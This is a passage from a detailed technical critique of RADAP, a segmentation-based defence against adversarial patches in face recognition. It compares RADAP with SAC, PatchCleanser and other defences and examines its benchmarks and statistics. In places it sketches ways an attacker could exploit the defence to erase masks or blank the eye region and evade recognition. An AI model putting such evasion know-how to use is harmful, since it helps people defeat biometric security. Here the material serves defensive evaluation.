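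The same rule can also uncover part of a patch. If the top bar of the frame is four pixels thick and lies across a cell boundary, with three rows above the boundary and one below, the upper cell contains 42 marked pixels and goes blank. The lower cell contains exactly 14, so the program clears those marks and exposes a strip of the pattern that the segmenter had found. Eight horizontal lines one pixel thick, one through each row of cells, would put 14 pixels in every cell. Together they would have 896 pixels, more than the spectacle frame, yet split and fill would erase the entire mask however accurate the segmenter was. A camera would probably blur lines this fine, so the weakness mainly applies to digital attacks.

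Clearing weak detections helps honest users because it removes small false alarms, such as a dozen pixels on an eyebrow, which SAC's last round could enlarge into a big hole. But the program cannot distinguish such a false alarm from the visible remnant of a patch that the attacker has almost hidden.

Liu and colleagues found that the method blanks too much when it uses too few cells, and too little when it uses too many. This happens because the threshold equals the side of a cell, so smaller cells need a larger share of their area marked before they are blanked.

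| Cells per side ($n$) | Pixels in a cell | Marked pixels needed | Share of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 784 | 29 | 3.7% |
| 8 | 196 | 15 | 7.7% |
| 16 | 49 | 8 | 16.3% |
| 56 | 4 | 3 | 75% |

At $n=112$, each cell is a single pixel, so its count can never exceed the threshold of 1 and every mask is empty. Liu and colleagues advise adjusting $n$ to the application, which in practice means guessing how thick the attacker's patches will be.

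### The colour of the hole

SAC multiplies the image by $1-M$, where $M$ is now the final mask. This sets every masked pixel to zero, which is black on SAC's scale from 0 to 1. In PatchZero, Xu and colleagues fill the masked pixels with the mean colour of the dataset. They also call this zero, because normalisation shifts the pixel values so that the mean becomes zero. RADAP also occludes the patch, but its description gives no fill colour.

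Anyone rebuilding such a system has to check whether the program masks the image before or after normalising it, because "zero" means black in the first case and mid-grey in the second. The colour probably matters less than using the same one in training and in operation, since a recogniser that has learned to ignore black regions may still react to grey ones. Liu, Levine and colleagues also suggest reconstructing the hidden content when a patch is faint. With any constant colour, the attacker loses control of the masked region's contents but keeps some control over its position and shape.

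### Teaching the recogniser to cope with holes

Even a perfect mask reduces accuracy. When Xu and colleagues blanked the exact patch area, 9% of each image, in aerial scenes, their classifier was about 87% accurate, compared with 92.9% on untouched images.

The position of an occlusion on a face matters as much as its size. Qiu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *End2End Occluded Face Recognition by Masking Corrupted Features*, pasted everyday objects over nine regions of the faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild. A recogniser trained on ordinary photographs judged 99.38% of the original pairs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 88.28% with the eyes covered and 81.12% with the upper face covered, where guessing would give 50%. Covering the mouth made little difference. This is a problem for the defence, because spectacle frames, forehead stickers and hats all lead it to mask the upper part of the face.

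The usual remedy is to train the recogniser on damaged faces. Cutout, an established training method, blanks a random rectangle in each training picture and leaves the correct answer unchanged. Because the eyes are missing from some pictures, the network has to learn to use the cheeks, nose and jaw as well. FCutout, RADAP's version, replaces the rectangle with an F-mask, the random blob that also shapes the segmenter's training patches. The aim is to prepare the recogniser for the variously shaped holes left when patches are removed.

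Liu and colleagues draw the blanked share of each training face uniformly between 0 and 1. On average, half of a face is missing, and one face in ten loses more than 90% of its pixels. These holes are often far larger than any patch the segmenter was trained to find, which makes sense because split and fill can easily turn a small patch into a large hole. Liu, Levine and colleagues did not retrain the detectors behind SAC, though they expect fine-tuning on images with random black blocks would help.

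Such training can make a recogniser less accurate on complete faces. Song, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Occlusion Robust Face Recognition Based on Mask Learning*, fine-tuned a recogniser on faces partly covered by objects, and its accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild fell from 99.20% to 98.68%. On MegaFace, where the system must find the right person among a million other faces, it fell from 74.40% to 68.81%. Qiu and colleagues saw a smaller drop on MegaFace, from 73.64% to 72.50%. RADAP's closed-set recogniser became more accurate on clean faces with FCutout, but it had only 100 people to tell apart.

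### Suppressing features instead of pixels

Song and colleagues argue that training on covered faces leaves a mismatch in the comparison. The embedding of a complete reference photograph contains information about the eyes that is missing from the embedding of a face in sunglasses, so the two differ even when they come from the same person. Their system, PDSN, removes the affected features from both embeddings.

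Song and colleagues' method works on the output of the recogniser's last convolutional layer, a stack of small maps that retain some information about position. They divide the aligned face into five by five blocks and prepare a mask for each of the nine central ones, since covering an outer block reduced accuracy by less than 0.1%. For each central block, they feed the network pairs of images that are identical except that an object covers the block in one of them. A small additional network learns which features change most between the two and hurt recognition. After averaging its output over about 200,000 pairs, they set the worst quarter of the features to zero and keep the rest. This gives a dictionary with one fixed mask of zeros and ones for each central block.

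In operation, a separate segmentation network finds the covered area. If sunglasses cover three blocks, the system combines their three masks with a logical AND, keeping a feature only if all three masks keep it. This removes between a quarter and three quarters of the features, depending on how much the masks overlap. The system removes the same features from the face on file before comparing the two. On MegaFace with covered faces, PDSN identified 56.34% correctly, compared with 53.03% for the recogniser trained on covered faces and 51.86% for the original. Its results on uncovered faces did not change.

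Qiu and colleagues' system, FROM, computes a feature mask for each image in a branch of the recogniser, so it needs neither the dictionary nor the separate segmentation network. The branch is also trained to produce masks from which the occlusion pattern can be identified, out of 226 possibilities (225 rectangles on a five-by-five grid, plus no occlusion). Mask values range from 0 to 1, so FROM can weaken a feature without deleting it.

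Rounding FROM's masks to zeros and ones at a cut-off of 0.5 lowered accuracy on heavily covered faces from 94.70% to 93.83%. In PDSN, however, rounding the masks raised accuracy on people in sunglasses from 96.67% to 98.19%. A plausible reason is that PDSN's unrounded values are averages over many faces, while FROM computes its values for each face individually.

Simply fine-tuning an ordinary recogniser on covered faces achieves most of FROM's gain in accuracy. On the same heavily covered faces, the ordinary recogniser scored 82.05% before fine-tuning and 94.10% after, within a percentage point of FROM. The difference is much larger when the threshold lets only one impostor pair in 10,000 pass. At that threshold, FROM accepted 65.03% of genuine pairs and the fine-tuned recogniser 50.87%. Access control needs strict thresholds, so feature masking may be more useful there than it appears from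 accuracy alone.

However, neither study includes an adversarial patch. Their coverings are objects such as cups, scarves and hands, which hide part of the face but are not designed to change the network's output. An adversarial pattern can alter features far from the patch, including ones that a mask learned from scarves would keep. FROM also computes its mask from the same features that the pattern corrupts. It is therefore safer to overwrite the patch's pixels before they reach the first layer. A designer could also blank the patch first and then use the patch mask to choose which features to drop, though the RADAP experiments do not include this combination.

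### Why evasion is harder to stop than impersonation

Suppose the defence removes exactly the frame from Anna's image and her face now scores 0.58 against her own photograph and 0.10 against Ben's. Both attacks have failed, since the system accepts her as Anna and rejects her as Ben. Now suppose that split and fill has blanked the eye region as well, and the scores are 0.36 and 0.08. She still cannot pass as Ben, but the system no longer recognises her as Anna. (These numbers are invented too.)

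To stop an impersonation, the defence only has to bring the score against the target back below the threshold. Covering the adversarial pattern is normally enough, because the pattern was what raised the score, and covering some skin with it does no harm. To stop an evasion, the defence has to raise the score against the attacker's own photograph above the threshold, and only visible parts of the face can raise it. Blacking out every suspicious image completely would therefore stop practically every impersonation but no evasions.

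There are exceptions for impersonation. An attacker who already resembles the target may not need the patch. Covering faces also makes different people look more alike to a recogniser, as Song and colleagues note, and blanking the same region in the reference photograph could strengthen this effect. A careful designer would therefore recalibrate the threshold using blanked faces.

RADAP's results are consistent with this account, although its accuracy measure hides the difference between evasion and impersonation. Without split and fill, accuracy was 92.55% with sticker-shaped patches and 87.46% with respirator-shaped patches, and both figures were the same for either goal. The attacker's goal hardly matters once the pattern is gone. But accuracy counts only the wearer's true name as correct, so if the recogniser mistakes a blanked face for some third person, the image counts as a failure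 of the defence even though the impersonation failed. The impersonation figures therefore understate how often the defence stopped the attack.

An evader might exploit the defence by making the segmenter mark pixels around his eyes, without needing to fool the recogniser. Fifteen marked pixels are enough to blank a cell, so 240 well-placed ones, less than 2% of the image, could make split and fill remove the 16 cells around the eyes.

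This is manageable at a staffed door. Liu, Levine and colleagues point out that a detected patch can also serve as an alarm, and a guard can ask the visitor to take the glasses off. When a camera is searching a crowd for wanted people, nobody is there to ask, and a large hole over the eyes may be enough for someone to evade recognition.

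## Tests with digital patches the defence was not trained on

RADAP's segmenter is trained only on randomly shaped patches that PGD has optimised to stop one particular MobileFaceNet from recognising the wearer. An attacker can use a different shape, optimisation method or target recogniser, or try to impersonate someone instead. Liu and colleagues varied each of these in turn and measured how often the defended system still recognised the wearer.

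The attackers in these tests compute the patch against the recogniser alone, and the segmenter then receives the finished image. This is a reasonable model of someone who doesn't know what software runs behind the camera, but a poor model of someone who has studied the system.

### The benchmark

For the closed-set tests, Liu and colleagues used photographs of 100 people from VGGFace2, split 7:1:2 between training, validation and testing. The recogniser was therefore trained on other photographs of every person in the test. For the open-set tests, they trained the recognisers on another large collection, MS-Celeb-1M, and tested them on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW).

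The test patches have five kinds of shape. Three are fixed and imitate things people wear: a spectacle frame, stickers and a respirator over the lower face. The two random kinds are rectangles, sometimes several on the same face, and F-masks, the irregular blobs used to train the segmenter.

The default attack is PGD with the 100 steps and cap of 0.3 described earlier. The table gives closed-set accuracy, in per cent, under evasion attacks on MobileFaceNet.

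| Defence | Spectacles | Sticker | Respirator | Rectangles | F-mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 14.12 | 5.51 |
| PatchCleanser | 5.18 | 63.21 | 0.44 | 49.30 | 12.10 |
| LGS | 47.26 | 60.75 | 13.35 | 54.90 | 22.40 |
| SAC | 30.76 | 90.66 | 79.24 | 88.98 | 21.83 |
| RADAP without split and fill | 91.39 | 92.55 | 87.46 | 92.11 | 78.86 |
| RADAP with split and fill | 84.72 | 91.28 | 83.55 | 89.97 | 69.79 |

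JPEG compression and DOA did worse than LGS on every shape. The undefended recogniser had ordinary training, without any blanked faces.

An attack that reduces the undefended recogniser's accuracy to zero lowers RADAP's by less than three percentage points on spectacles, from about 94% without any attack. F-masks are the hardest shape, even though the segmenter was trained on them. Perfect segmentation would have improved the result by only a few hundredths of a point, so the likely reason is that F-masks hide more of the face.

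Split and fill lowers accuracy for every shape, by 1.27 points on stickers and by 9.07 on F-masks. The headline figure of 91.39% on spectacles comes from the version without this step, which an informed attacker can beat. The complete system scores 84.72%. Liu and colleagues report both figures, but quoting the first alongside the complete system's resistance to informed attackers would be misleading because the two results come from different versions of the defence.

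### Why PatchCleanser fails on spectacles

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, mainly consider an attacker who places one square patch anywhere in the image and a defender who has a cautious estimate of its size. The defender prepares a set of masks, at least one of which will cover the whole patch wherever it is. On an attacked image, the prediction with that mask is usually correct, and its difference from the predictions with other masks triggers a second round of masking.

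A spectacle frame defeats PatchCleanser's first step. A square large enough to cover a frame 80 pixels wide hides about half of an aligned face. Smaller squares each leave part of the frame visible, so the classifier may give the same wrong name every time. PatchCleanser then returns that name, because it takes matching predictions to mean the image is clean.

Xiang and colleagues report their main ImageNet guarantee for a square that covers 2% of the image, which would be about 16 pixels wide on an aligned face. They also analyse other rectangles and pairs of patches, so the method is not limited to that case. Liu and colleagues do not give the mask sizes they chose. The score of 5.18% therefore confirms that PatchCleanser is unsuited to a large, thin patch.

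### Whether the comparison with SAC is fair

SAC is the more informative comparison because, like RADAP, it segments the patch and blanks it out. It scores within about eight points of RADAP on stickers, rectangles and respirators, but trails by roughly 60 points on spectacles and F-masks.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to complex outlines and to patches with several holes, which do not suit SAC's shape completion. A worked example supports this explanation. If the segmenter perfectly marks a spectacle frame of 815 pixels, spread evenly over 80 columns and 25 rows of the upper face, no square qualifies in the first six rounds of SAC's search, using the square sizes that Liu, Levine and colleagues published for overhead images. In the seventh round, a square 75 pixels wide qualifies because it differs from the mask by about 87% of its area, which is within the tolerance of 0.894.

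Many such squares qualify, because the square can move far up or down and still contain the frame. SAC blanks them all, and together they cover about 90 columns and nearly every row, which is close to four fifths of the image. So a perfect segmentation would lead SAC to black out practically the whole face. If the defender allowed only small squares, none would contain enough of the frame to qualify, and shape completion would return an empty mask.

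RADAP does not give the square sizes it used for SAC, so both failures are possible in its benchmark. But over-blanking probably does not explain all of SAC's errors. If SAC had blacked out the face, its accuracy should not depend much on the attacker's goal, yet on spectacles it is 30.76% for evasion and 61.99% for impersonation. This suggests that some of the pattern often stayed visible.

Liu and colleagues do not mention whether their version of SAC also blanked the segmenter's own mask. This is the published remedy for an unknown patch shape, and it would have kept shape completion from uncovering anything the segmenter found.

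RADAP and SAC were also tested with different recognisers. RADAP's was trained on faces with F-mask holes (FCutout), while the SAC figures in the main comparison match those for a recogniser trained with plain rectangular Cutout. When Liu and colleagues gave SAC the FCutout recogniser, its accuracy on stickers rose to 92.49%, cutting RADAP's lead from 1.89 points to 0.06. On respirators it rose to 83.47%, cutting the lead from 8.22 points to 3.99. The change did not usefully help on spectacles, where SAC scored 29.50%.

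SAC's accuracy on clean faces varies between comparisons, although no attack can affect it. It is 92.97% in the main comparison, 92.76% in the comparison for one of the other attacks and 92.12% for the remaining two, while RADAP's is 94.00% throughout. Liu and colleagues probably did not run SAC with identical settings each time, but differences of this size cannot explain a gap of 60 points.

A better baseline for spectacles is a segmenter without SAC's assumption that patches are square. One of RADAP's component tests used something close to this. Its segmenter was trained on rectangular patches with the ordinary pixel loss, and its mask went straight to the FCutout recogniser. It reached 78.55% on spectacles. The jump from 29.50% to 78.55% must come largely from dropping shape completion, though the segmenter's training also differs from SAC's. RADAP's own innovations account for the remaining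 13 points, which is a real improvement over a sensible baseline but much smaller than the gain in the headline comparison.

### Other goals, recognisers and attacks

The segmenter was trained only on evasion patches but found impersonation patches just as well. Without split and fill, RADAP's accuracy was 91.42% on spectacles and 78.79% on F-masks, and its accuracy on every shape was within 0.12 points of the evasion result. This is consistent with the segmenter responding to the texture that PGD leaves, since both kinds of patch are made with the same procedure and the same cap.

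The weaker defences, by contrast, did considerably better against impersonation than against evasion. On spectacles, LGS scored 47.26% against evasion and 68.04% against impersonation, while DOA scored 3.15% and 29.21%. Evasion is again harder to stop, because whatever remains of the attack after the defence directly hinders correct identification of the wearer.

Liu and colleagues then attacked three other closed-set recognisers, keeping the segmenter from the MobileFaceNet experiments. Two of them, IResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0, are convolutional networks. The third, Swin-T, is a transformer, which divides the image into small tiles and learns how they relate to one another. RADAP without split and fill scored between 91.25% and 93.87% on spectacles, and between 80.88% and 83.78% on F-masks, slightly better than with MobileFaceNet. The segmenter evidently still detects patches computed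 against a different kind of network.

These tests also give a fairer comparison with SAC. The two defences have almost equal accuracy on clean faces (95.12% and 95.13% with IResNet50, for example), which suggests that they used the same recogniser. RADAP's lead on respirators was 2.70 to 4.90 points, in line with the corrected MobileFaceNet figure. SAC scored only 11.61% to 24.75% on spectacles.

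The tests also varied the attack method, using Auto-PGD, TAP and RSTAM. Auto-PGD adjusts its step size during optimisation. TAP produces patches with varied facial attributes and styles. RSTAM randomly rotates, scales and shifts the image during optimisation so that the patch does not depend on one exact pose. Against all three, RADAP's accuracy without split and fill stayed within 1.5 points of its accuracy against PGD for every patch shape.

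Liu and colleagues call these attacks stronger than PGD, but their results only partly support this. TAP was stronger against some defences, cutting JPEG's accuracy on spectacles from 29.96% under PGD to 6.99%. Auto-PGD appears to have been weaker than PGD in this benchmark. The five other defences scored higher against it than against PGD on every shape, with one exception of a tenth of a point. DOA gives the clearest evidence, because it is just a recogniser with different training and has no filter or segmenter that an attacker could overlook. Its accuracy on spectacles was 12.42% against Auto-PGD and 3.15% against PGD. RADAP's stable scores therefore show that its segmenter copes with some variety in how attackers produce patches, but they give less evidence that it withstands stronger attacks.

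### Open-set results depend on the recogniser

For the open-set tests, Liu and colleagues reused the segmenter without retraining it, so the faces, the recognisers and most of the patch outlines were new to it. The recognisers covered three network designs and three training losses (ArcFace, MagFace and MV-Softmax), which are different rules for teaching a network to represent photographs of one person as similar and photographs of different people as dissimilar.

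The next table gives the TAR at FAR 0.001, in per cent, under evasion attacks. The RADAP figures are without split and fill.

| Recogniser | RADAP, spectacles | RADAP, respirator | LGS, spectacles | LGS, respirator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFaceNet, ArcFace | 83.93 | 66.30 | 32.83 | 50.40 |
| MobileFaceNet, MagFace | 79.63 | 72.10 | 29.43 | 57.03 |
| MobileFaceNet, MV-Softmax | 85.13 | 70.10 | 42.16 | 57.53 |
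| IResNet50, MV-Softmax | 97.93 | 92.80 | 73.66 | 74.26 |
| Swin-T, MV-Softmax | 98.83 | 95.56 | 97.10 | 92.86 |

When the attacker wears a respirator patch, the defended system rejects about a third of genuine pairs with the ArcFace MobileFaceNet, but fewer than one in twenty with Swin-T. On clean faces the same two systems accept 98.20% and 99.66% of genuine pairs, respectively, so performance on clean faces is little guide to this difference.

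The network design seems to matter much more than the training loss. The three MobileFaceNets are within six percentage points of one another on respirators, while the three recognisers trained with the MV-Softmax loss range from 70.10% to 95.56%. MobileFaceNet is a compact network for phones, and it may have less capacity to identify someone from the eyes and forehead.

However, the Swin-T result cannot all be credited to RADAP. LGS, which only smooths busy regions, comes within three points of RADAP on every shape with that recogniser, and even JPEG compression reaches 91.00% on spectacles. The patches against Swin-T seem to have been so fragile that almost any change to the image stopped them working. Liu and colleagues give no figures for the open-set tests without a defence, so readers cannot tell how much damage the attacks did or how much of it the defence undid.

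SAC accepted only 0.00% to 6.46% of genuine pairs under spectacles and at most 0.20% under F-masks, but at least 96.96% under stickers with every recogniser. These results fit the account of shape completion given above. Scores would fall near zero if the recogniser received either an almost entirely black face, which gives it nothing to match, or an untouched patch, which leaves it fully exposed to the attack.

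Once again, split and fill reduces performance, mostly for the weaker networks. On spectacles, it lowers the ArcFace MobileFaceNet from 83.93% to 73.10%, but Swin-T only from 98.83% to 97.73%. Blanking a generous area does much less harm when the recogniser handles missing pixels well.

The open-set tests do not include impersonation. This is a serious gap, because impersonation is the main danger for a phone or a door lock, where an attacker wants the system to accept him as the owner. The closed-set impersonation results are encouraging, but they come from a system that chooses among 100 names, so they do not measure how often a stranger whose face is partly blanked out would score above an acceptance threshold.

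### Three impostor pairs

A TAR at FAR 0.001 is only as reliable as the threshold used, which depends on how many impostor pairs the tester has. Liu and colleagues do not state how many pairs they used, but their percentages contain a clue, because every open-set figure ends in 0, 3 or 6. Dividing whole numbers by 3,000 and truncating the percentages to two decimals produces this pattern. For example, 2,518 accepted pairs out of 3,000 is 83.9333...%, which becomes 83.93, and 2,867 is 95.5666...%, which becomes 95.56.

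The standard LFW test has 3,000 genuine pairs (same person) and 3,000 impostor pairs (different people), according to *Cross-Quality LFW* (2021). Researchers still use those numbers, as in *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026). If Liu and colleagues followed the standard protocol for impostors too, a FAR of 0.001 corresponds to three impostor pairs. This is an inference from the rounding and the usual practice, and the RADAP paper neither confirms it nor rules it out.

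The nominal false acceptance rate of one in a thousand is a rough estimate, because the threshold is based on only three pairs. A couple of lookalikes in the test set, or one mislabelled photograph, could move the threshold noticeably. If the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the actual rate, with the threshold at the third-highest of 3,000 impostor scores, would run from about one in 5,000 to one in 400.

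*Position* (2026), a paper about age estimation that also tests face verification, describes the same problem at a stricter setting. At a false match rate of 0.01%, fewer than one of LFW's 3,000 impostor pairs would pass on average, so the paper reports its main results at 1%. RADAP's setting is between these two rates, which makes it usable but imprecise.

The photographs themselves allow a much larger test. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) scored two million impostor pairs from LFW, enough for about 2,000 of them to pass at a FAR of 0.001. An older alternative called BLUFR compares about 9,700 LFW faces with one another in each trial, for over 47 million scores. *Face Search at Scale* (2015) used both protocols and found a large difference for one commercial system, which had 90.35% accuracy on the standard test but accepted only 58.56% of genuine pairs under BLUFR at a FAR of 0.1%. (The two figures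 measure different things, so only part of that difference comes from the harder test.)

The uncertainty matters most for the MobileFaceNets, where many genuine pairs must score near the threshold and a small shift could move hundreds of them across it. It matters less for the contrast between MobileFaceNet and Swin-T under respirators, which is too large and too consistent across three training losses to be due to chance in three pairs. Small differences are not meaningful. On stickers with Swin-T, for example, RADAP scored 99.50% and LGS 99.46%, a difference of one pair.

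### How unfamiliar the patches were

Liu and colleagues describe the test outlines as unseen, which is accurate for spectacles, stickers, respirators and rectangles. Each F-mask is new, but it comes from the same random generator as the training patches, so the F-mask column measures how well the segmenter handles shapes like those it trained on. SAC was not trained on such shapes, though the rectangles probably favour it a little.

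The patches were also probably limited to the same strength as those used to train the segmenter, since every test uses the cap of 0.3 by default. Under this cap, a skin pixel with a brightness of 0.6 can become anything from 0.3 to 0.9, whereas an opaque sticker could make it black or white. If Liu and colleagues trained their copy of SAC on uncapped patches, as its designers did, it was at a disadvantage in this benchmark. The disadvantage cannot have been severe, because SAC scored over 90% on stickers under the same cap.

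The cap could bias RADAP's own results in either direction. Opaque stickers should be easier to segment, but each pixel the segmenter misses may do more harm. A test at several strengths would settle the question. Liu and colleagues vary the size and number of the patches but report no such test.

All of the patches are digital, so the spectacle frame sits on exactly the pixels the attacker chose. The face detector and the alignment step never process the patch. They would process a real frame, and a slightly tilted or shifted crop could affect both the attack and the segmenter.

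Liu and colleagues give one number for each combination of defence, shape and recogniser, and don't indicate how much it would vary if they repeated the test. Liu, Levine and colleagues ran three rounds of their own evaluation of SAC, with different random patch positions, and reported the spread. Such variation hardly matters for a gap of 60 points, but it could matter for RADAP's leads over SAC on stickers, many of which are smaller than one point.

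Other researchers would have trouble checking these results. The journal version lists the data as confidential, which is odd because the study used three named research collections. To repeat the closed-set tests, they would need to know which 100 people Liu and colleagues chose from VGGFace2 and how they divided the photographs, and would have to guess the mask sizes for SAC and PatchCleanser.

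## Component tests and the cost on clean faces

In both the 2023 preprint of RADAP and the journal version, Liu and colleagues claim "clean accuracy higher than that of the undefended Vanilla model". This is surprising because the defence works by deleting parts of faces. In the closed-set test, Vanilla, a recogniser with ordinary training, correctly identifies 89.43% of the clean faces. RADAP correctly identifies 94.00% without split and fill and 94.01% with it.

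The claim is therefore true, but the comparison changes two things at once. RADAP adds a segmenter and also uses a recogniser trained on partly blanked faces.

### Where the gain comes from

Liu and colleagues' component tests separate the effects of these two changes. They trained the closed-set MobileFaceNet in three ways and tested each version with and without a defence. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean faces.

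| Training | No defence | SAC | RADAP's segmenter | Segmenter with split and fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.43 | 89.31 | 89.43 | 88.62 |
| Cutout (rectangular holes) | 92.97 | 92.97 | 92.97 | 92.86 |
| FCutout (F-mask holes) | 94.09 | 94.02 | 94.00 | 94.01 |

The gain on clean faces comes entirely from training with FCutout, which raises accuracy by 4.66 percentage points with no defence running. Adding the segmenter then lowers accuracy by 0.09 points. Plain Cutout, an established training method, accounts for 3.54 of the 4.66 points. With the ordinary recogniser, the complete defence scores 88.62%, 0.81 points below the undefended system. An operator who cared only about clean faces would do best to retrain the recogniser and leave out the segmenter.

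Liu and colleagues don't give the number of test photographs, but it must be more than about 6,600. They report accuracies of 94.00%, 94.01% and 94.02%, and three different counts of correct answers can be that close together only in a test of that size. VGGFace2 has roughly 360 photographs per person, so a fifth of the photographs of 100 people would be about 7,200. On that estimate, the segmenter reduces the number of correct answers by six or seven, while FCutout increases it by more than 330.

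A commercial recogniser would probably gain less. The closed-set recogniser learned from only about 25,000 photographs, if the same estimate holds, and networks trained on so few images tend to memorise them. Blanking random parts of each image is a good way to prevent this. Song and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues used much larger training sets, and their recognisers became slightly worse on uncovered faces after training on covered ones. RADAP's open-set recognisers, trained on MS-Celeb-1M, could have settled the question, but Liu and colleagues report no open-set results for ordinary training.

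Different training also explains why RADAP scores about one point higher than SAC on clean faces in the main comparison. When both defences use the FCutout recogniser, they reduce accuracy on clean faces by the same small amount.

Both reduce accuracy on clean faces less than methods that alter every image. JPEG compression scores 88.57% and LGS 87.59%, which would be drops of 0.86 and 1.84 points if Liu and colleagues ran them with the ordinary recogniser. DOA, which trains the recogniser on adversarial patches, reaches only 80.07%. In the open-set tests with the three MobileFaceNets, LGS accepts 89% to 91% of clean genuine pairs, and RADAP accepts about 98%. Segmenters have an advantage on clean faces because they leave an image unchanged when they find no patch.

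### What a perfect mask would recover

Liu and colleagues also tested occluding exactly the pixels the attacker had changed, using the true mask, which no real operator could have, instead of the segmenter's prediction. Any accuracy this fails to recover must be lost because part of the face is hidden. If accuracy is lower with the segmenter's mask, segmentation errors account for the difference.

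On spectacles, the FCutout recogniser scores 91.42% with the true mask and 91.39% with the segmenter, compared with 94.09% on clean faces. Hiding the pixels therefore lowers the score by 2.67 points, and segmentation errors lower it by another 0.03, or about two faces. The next table gives the same breakdown for every shape, in percentage points, along with the further loss from split and fill.

| Patch shape | Hidden pixels | Segmentation errors | Split and fill |
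|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacles | 2.67 | 0.03 | 6.67 |
| Sticker | 1.53 | 0.01 | 1.27 |
| Respirator | 6.63 | 0.00 | 3.91 |
| Rectangles | 1.97 | 0.01 | 2.14 |
| F-mask | 15.19 | 0.04 | 9.07 |

A better segmenter would barely help against these attacks. The loss from split and fill is much larger, and on spectacles it is two and a half times the loss from the hidden pixels. An operator accepts that loss in exchange for protection against attackers who know about the segmenter.

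Recognition accuracy is a coarse measure of the predicted masks, so this doesn't prove that they are nearly perfect. The attacker optimised the pattern as a whole, so a few uncovered pixels may do no harm. Liu and colleagues don't report how many patch pixels the segmenter found, whereas Xu and colleagues did for PatchZero. With the ordinary recogniser, accuracy was slightly higher with the predicted masks than with the true ones on stickers (82.97% to 82.96%) and rectangles (79.29% to 79.27%). The predicted masks must therefore differ a little from the true ones, but accuracy differences of a few hundredths of a point are negligible.

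How much hiding pixels lowers a recogniser's score depends heavily on its training. With a perfect mask over the spectacles, the ordinary recogniser scores only 64.23%, the Cutout version 88.70% and the FCutout version 91.42%. Training on images with holes helps a recogniser handle missing pixels, but it does not protect it from the patches themselves. Without a segmenter, the FCutout recogniser scores zero on spectacles and respirators and 0.32% on stickers.

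FCutout beats Cutout on every shape when the segmenter works alone. With split and fill, Cutout is slightly ahead on spectacles, at 85.14% to 84.72%, but FCutout still leads by one to five points on the other shapes. This is possibly because split and fill makes blocky holes, which look more like Cutout's rectangles than like F-masks. The gap on spectacles is only about thirty faces, and another training run might reverse it.

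### Patch shapes and edge weights

Unlike a standard segmenter, RADAP's trains on F-patches instead of rectangles and uses a loss that gives extra weight to the patch border. Liu and colleagues tested all four combinations of training patch and loss, with the FCutout recogniser and without split and fill. Accuracies are again in per cent.

| Training patches and loss | Clean | Spectacles | Sticker | Respirator | Rectangles | F-mask |
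|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles, ordinary loss | 94.08 | 78.55 | 92.53 | 86.47 | 92.11 | 65.87 |
| Rectangles, edge-aware loss | 94.02 | 90.64 | 92.53 | 87.25 | 92.12 | 77.57 |
| F-patches, ordinary loss | 93.93 | 91.20 | 92.30 | 87.34 | 92.05 | 78.76 |
| F-patches, edge-aware loss | 94.00 | 91.39 | 92.55 | 87.46 | 92.11 | 78.86 |

On spectacles, the edge-aware loss alone gains 12.09 points, the F-patches alone gain 12.65, and the two together gain 12.84, so either change brings nearly the whole benefit. The pattern is the same for F-masks. On stickers and rectangles there was almost nothing to gain, because the simplest segmenter was already within 0.03 points of the true mask.

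Both changes probably help by making the segmenter more accurate at patch borders. About 11% of the pixels in a square patch 35 pixels wide lie on the border, compared with half of those in a spectacle bar four pixels thick. Errors at the border therefore leave much of a spectacle frame exposed but little of a square. The edge-aware loss gives each border pixel more weight, while the ragged F-patches give the network more border to learn from. This explanation is consistent with Liu and colleagues' example images, in which the edge-aware loss visibly improves the outlines found by the segmenter trained on rectangles.

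Liu and colleagues write that the combination performs best. It does on spectacles, but by only 0.19 points over F-patches with the ordinary loss, and they report no repeated training runs. The simplest segmenter did best on clean faces, where it lost 0.01 points, compared with 0.09 for the full recipe. That difference is about six faces and could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the more elaborate training makes the segmenter safer for honest users.

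### False alarms on honest faces

The clean accuracies also give a lower limit on how often the segmenter wrongly marks clean faces. Split and fill only enlarges what the segmenter marks, so accuracy could not change if the segmenter marked nothing. With the ordinary recogniser, the complete defence lowers clean accuracy by 0.81 points. A grid cell is blanked only if at least 15 of its pixels are marked, so the segmenter must have marked that many in at least one cell on at least 0.81% of clean faces.

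The closed-set Swin-T results give a higher minimum. Adding split and fill lowers the model's accuracy from 92.41% to 91.37%, so the segmenter probably raises false alarms on at least 1% of clean faces. The real share is probably higher, because blanking a cell or two often won't change the recogniser's answer.

FCutout makes these alarms nearly harmless without preventing them. With the complete defence, MobileFaceNet loses 0.81 points after ordinary training, 0.11 after Cutout and 0.08 after FCutout, though the defence presumably blanks much the same cells each time. Of the other closed-set recognisers, IResNet50 loses 0.14 points and EfficientNet-B0 loses 0.26 when split and fill is added. Swin-T loses only 0.13 points in the open-set tests, so its poor closed-set result probably has more to do with the small training set than with the network's design.

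An average over all clean faces can hide much worse results for some people. Liu and colleagues do not report separate results for people in ordinary spectacles, medical masks or heavy make-up. Both of their test collections date from before the COVID-19 pandemic and probably contain few medical masks. If a fifth of users wore glasses and only they triggered false alarms, an overall rate of 1% would mean 5% for people with glasses, and the same people would probably have trouble day after day.

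We can only guess which face coverings would trigger the segmenter. It learned to find the fine, colourful noise that PGD produces, so it may well ignore a plain black frame or a light-blue medical mask. A printed scarf, a lace veil or face paint looks more like an adversarial patch. The harm also depends on how much of the face the covering leaves visible. The recogniser loses little if the segmenter blanks a cloth mask, because the cloth already hid the skin, but blanking clear lenses or make-up removes parts of the face that it could have used.

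This would be easy to measure without running any attacks. It requires only clean photographs labelled by what people are wearing and a count of the faces on which the segmenter marks anything.

The count would matter even more if the operator used detections to alert a guard, as Liu, Levine and colleagues suggest for SAC. If ten of 100,000 visitors wore an adversarial patch, a false-alarm rate of 1% would give the guard about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. Most guards would presumably stop paying attention after a few days.

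### Five pairs in 3,000

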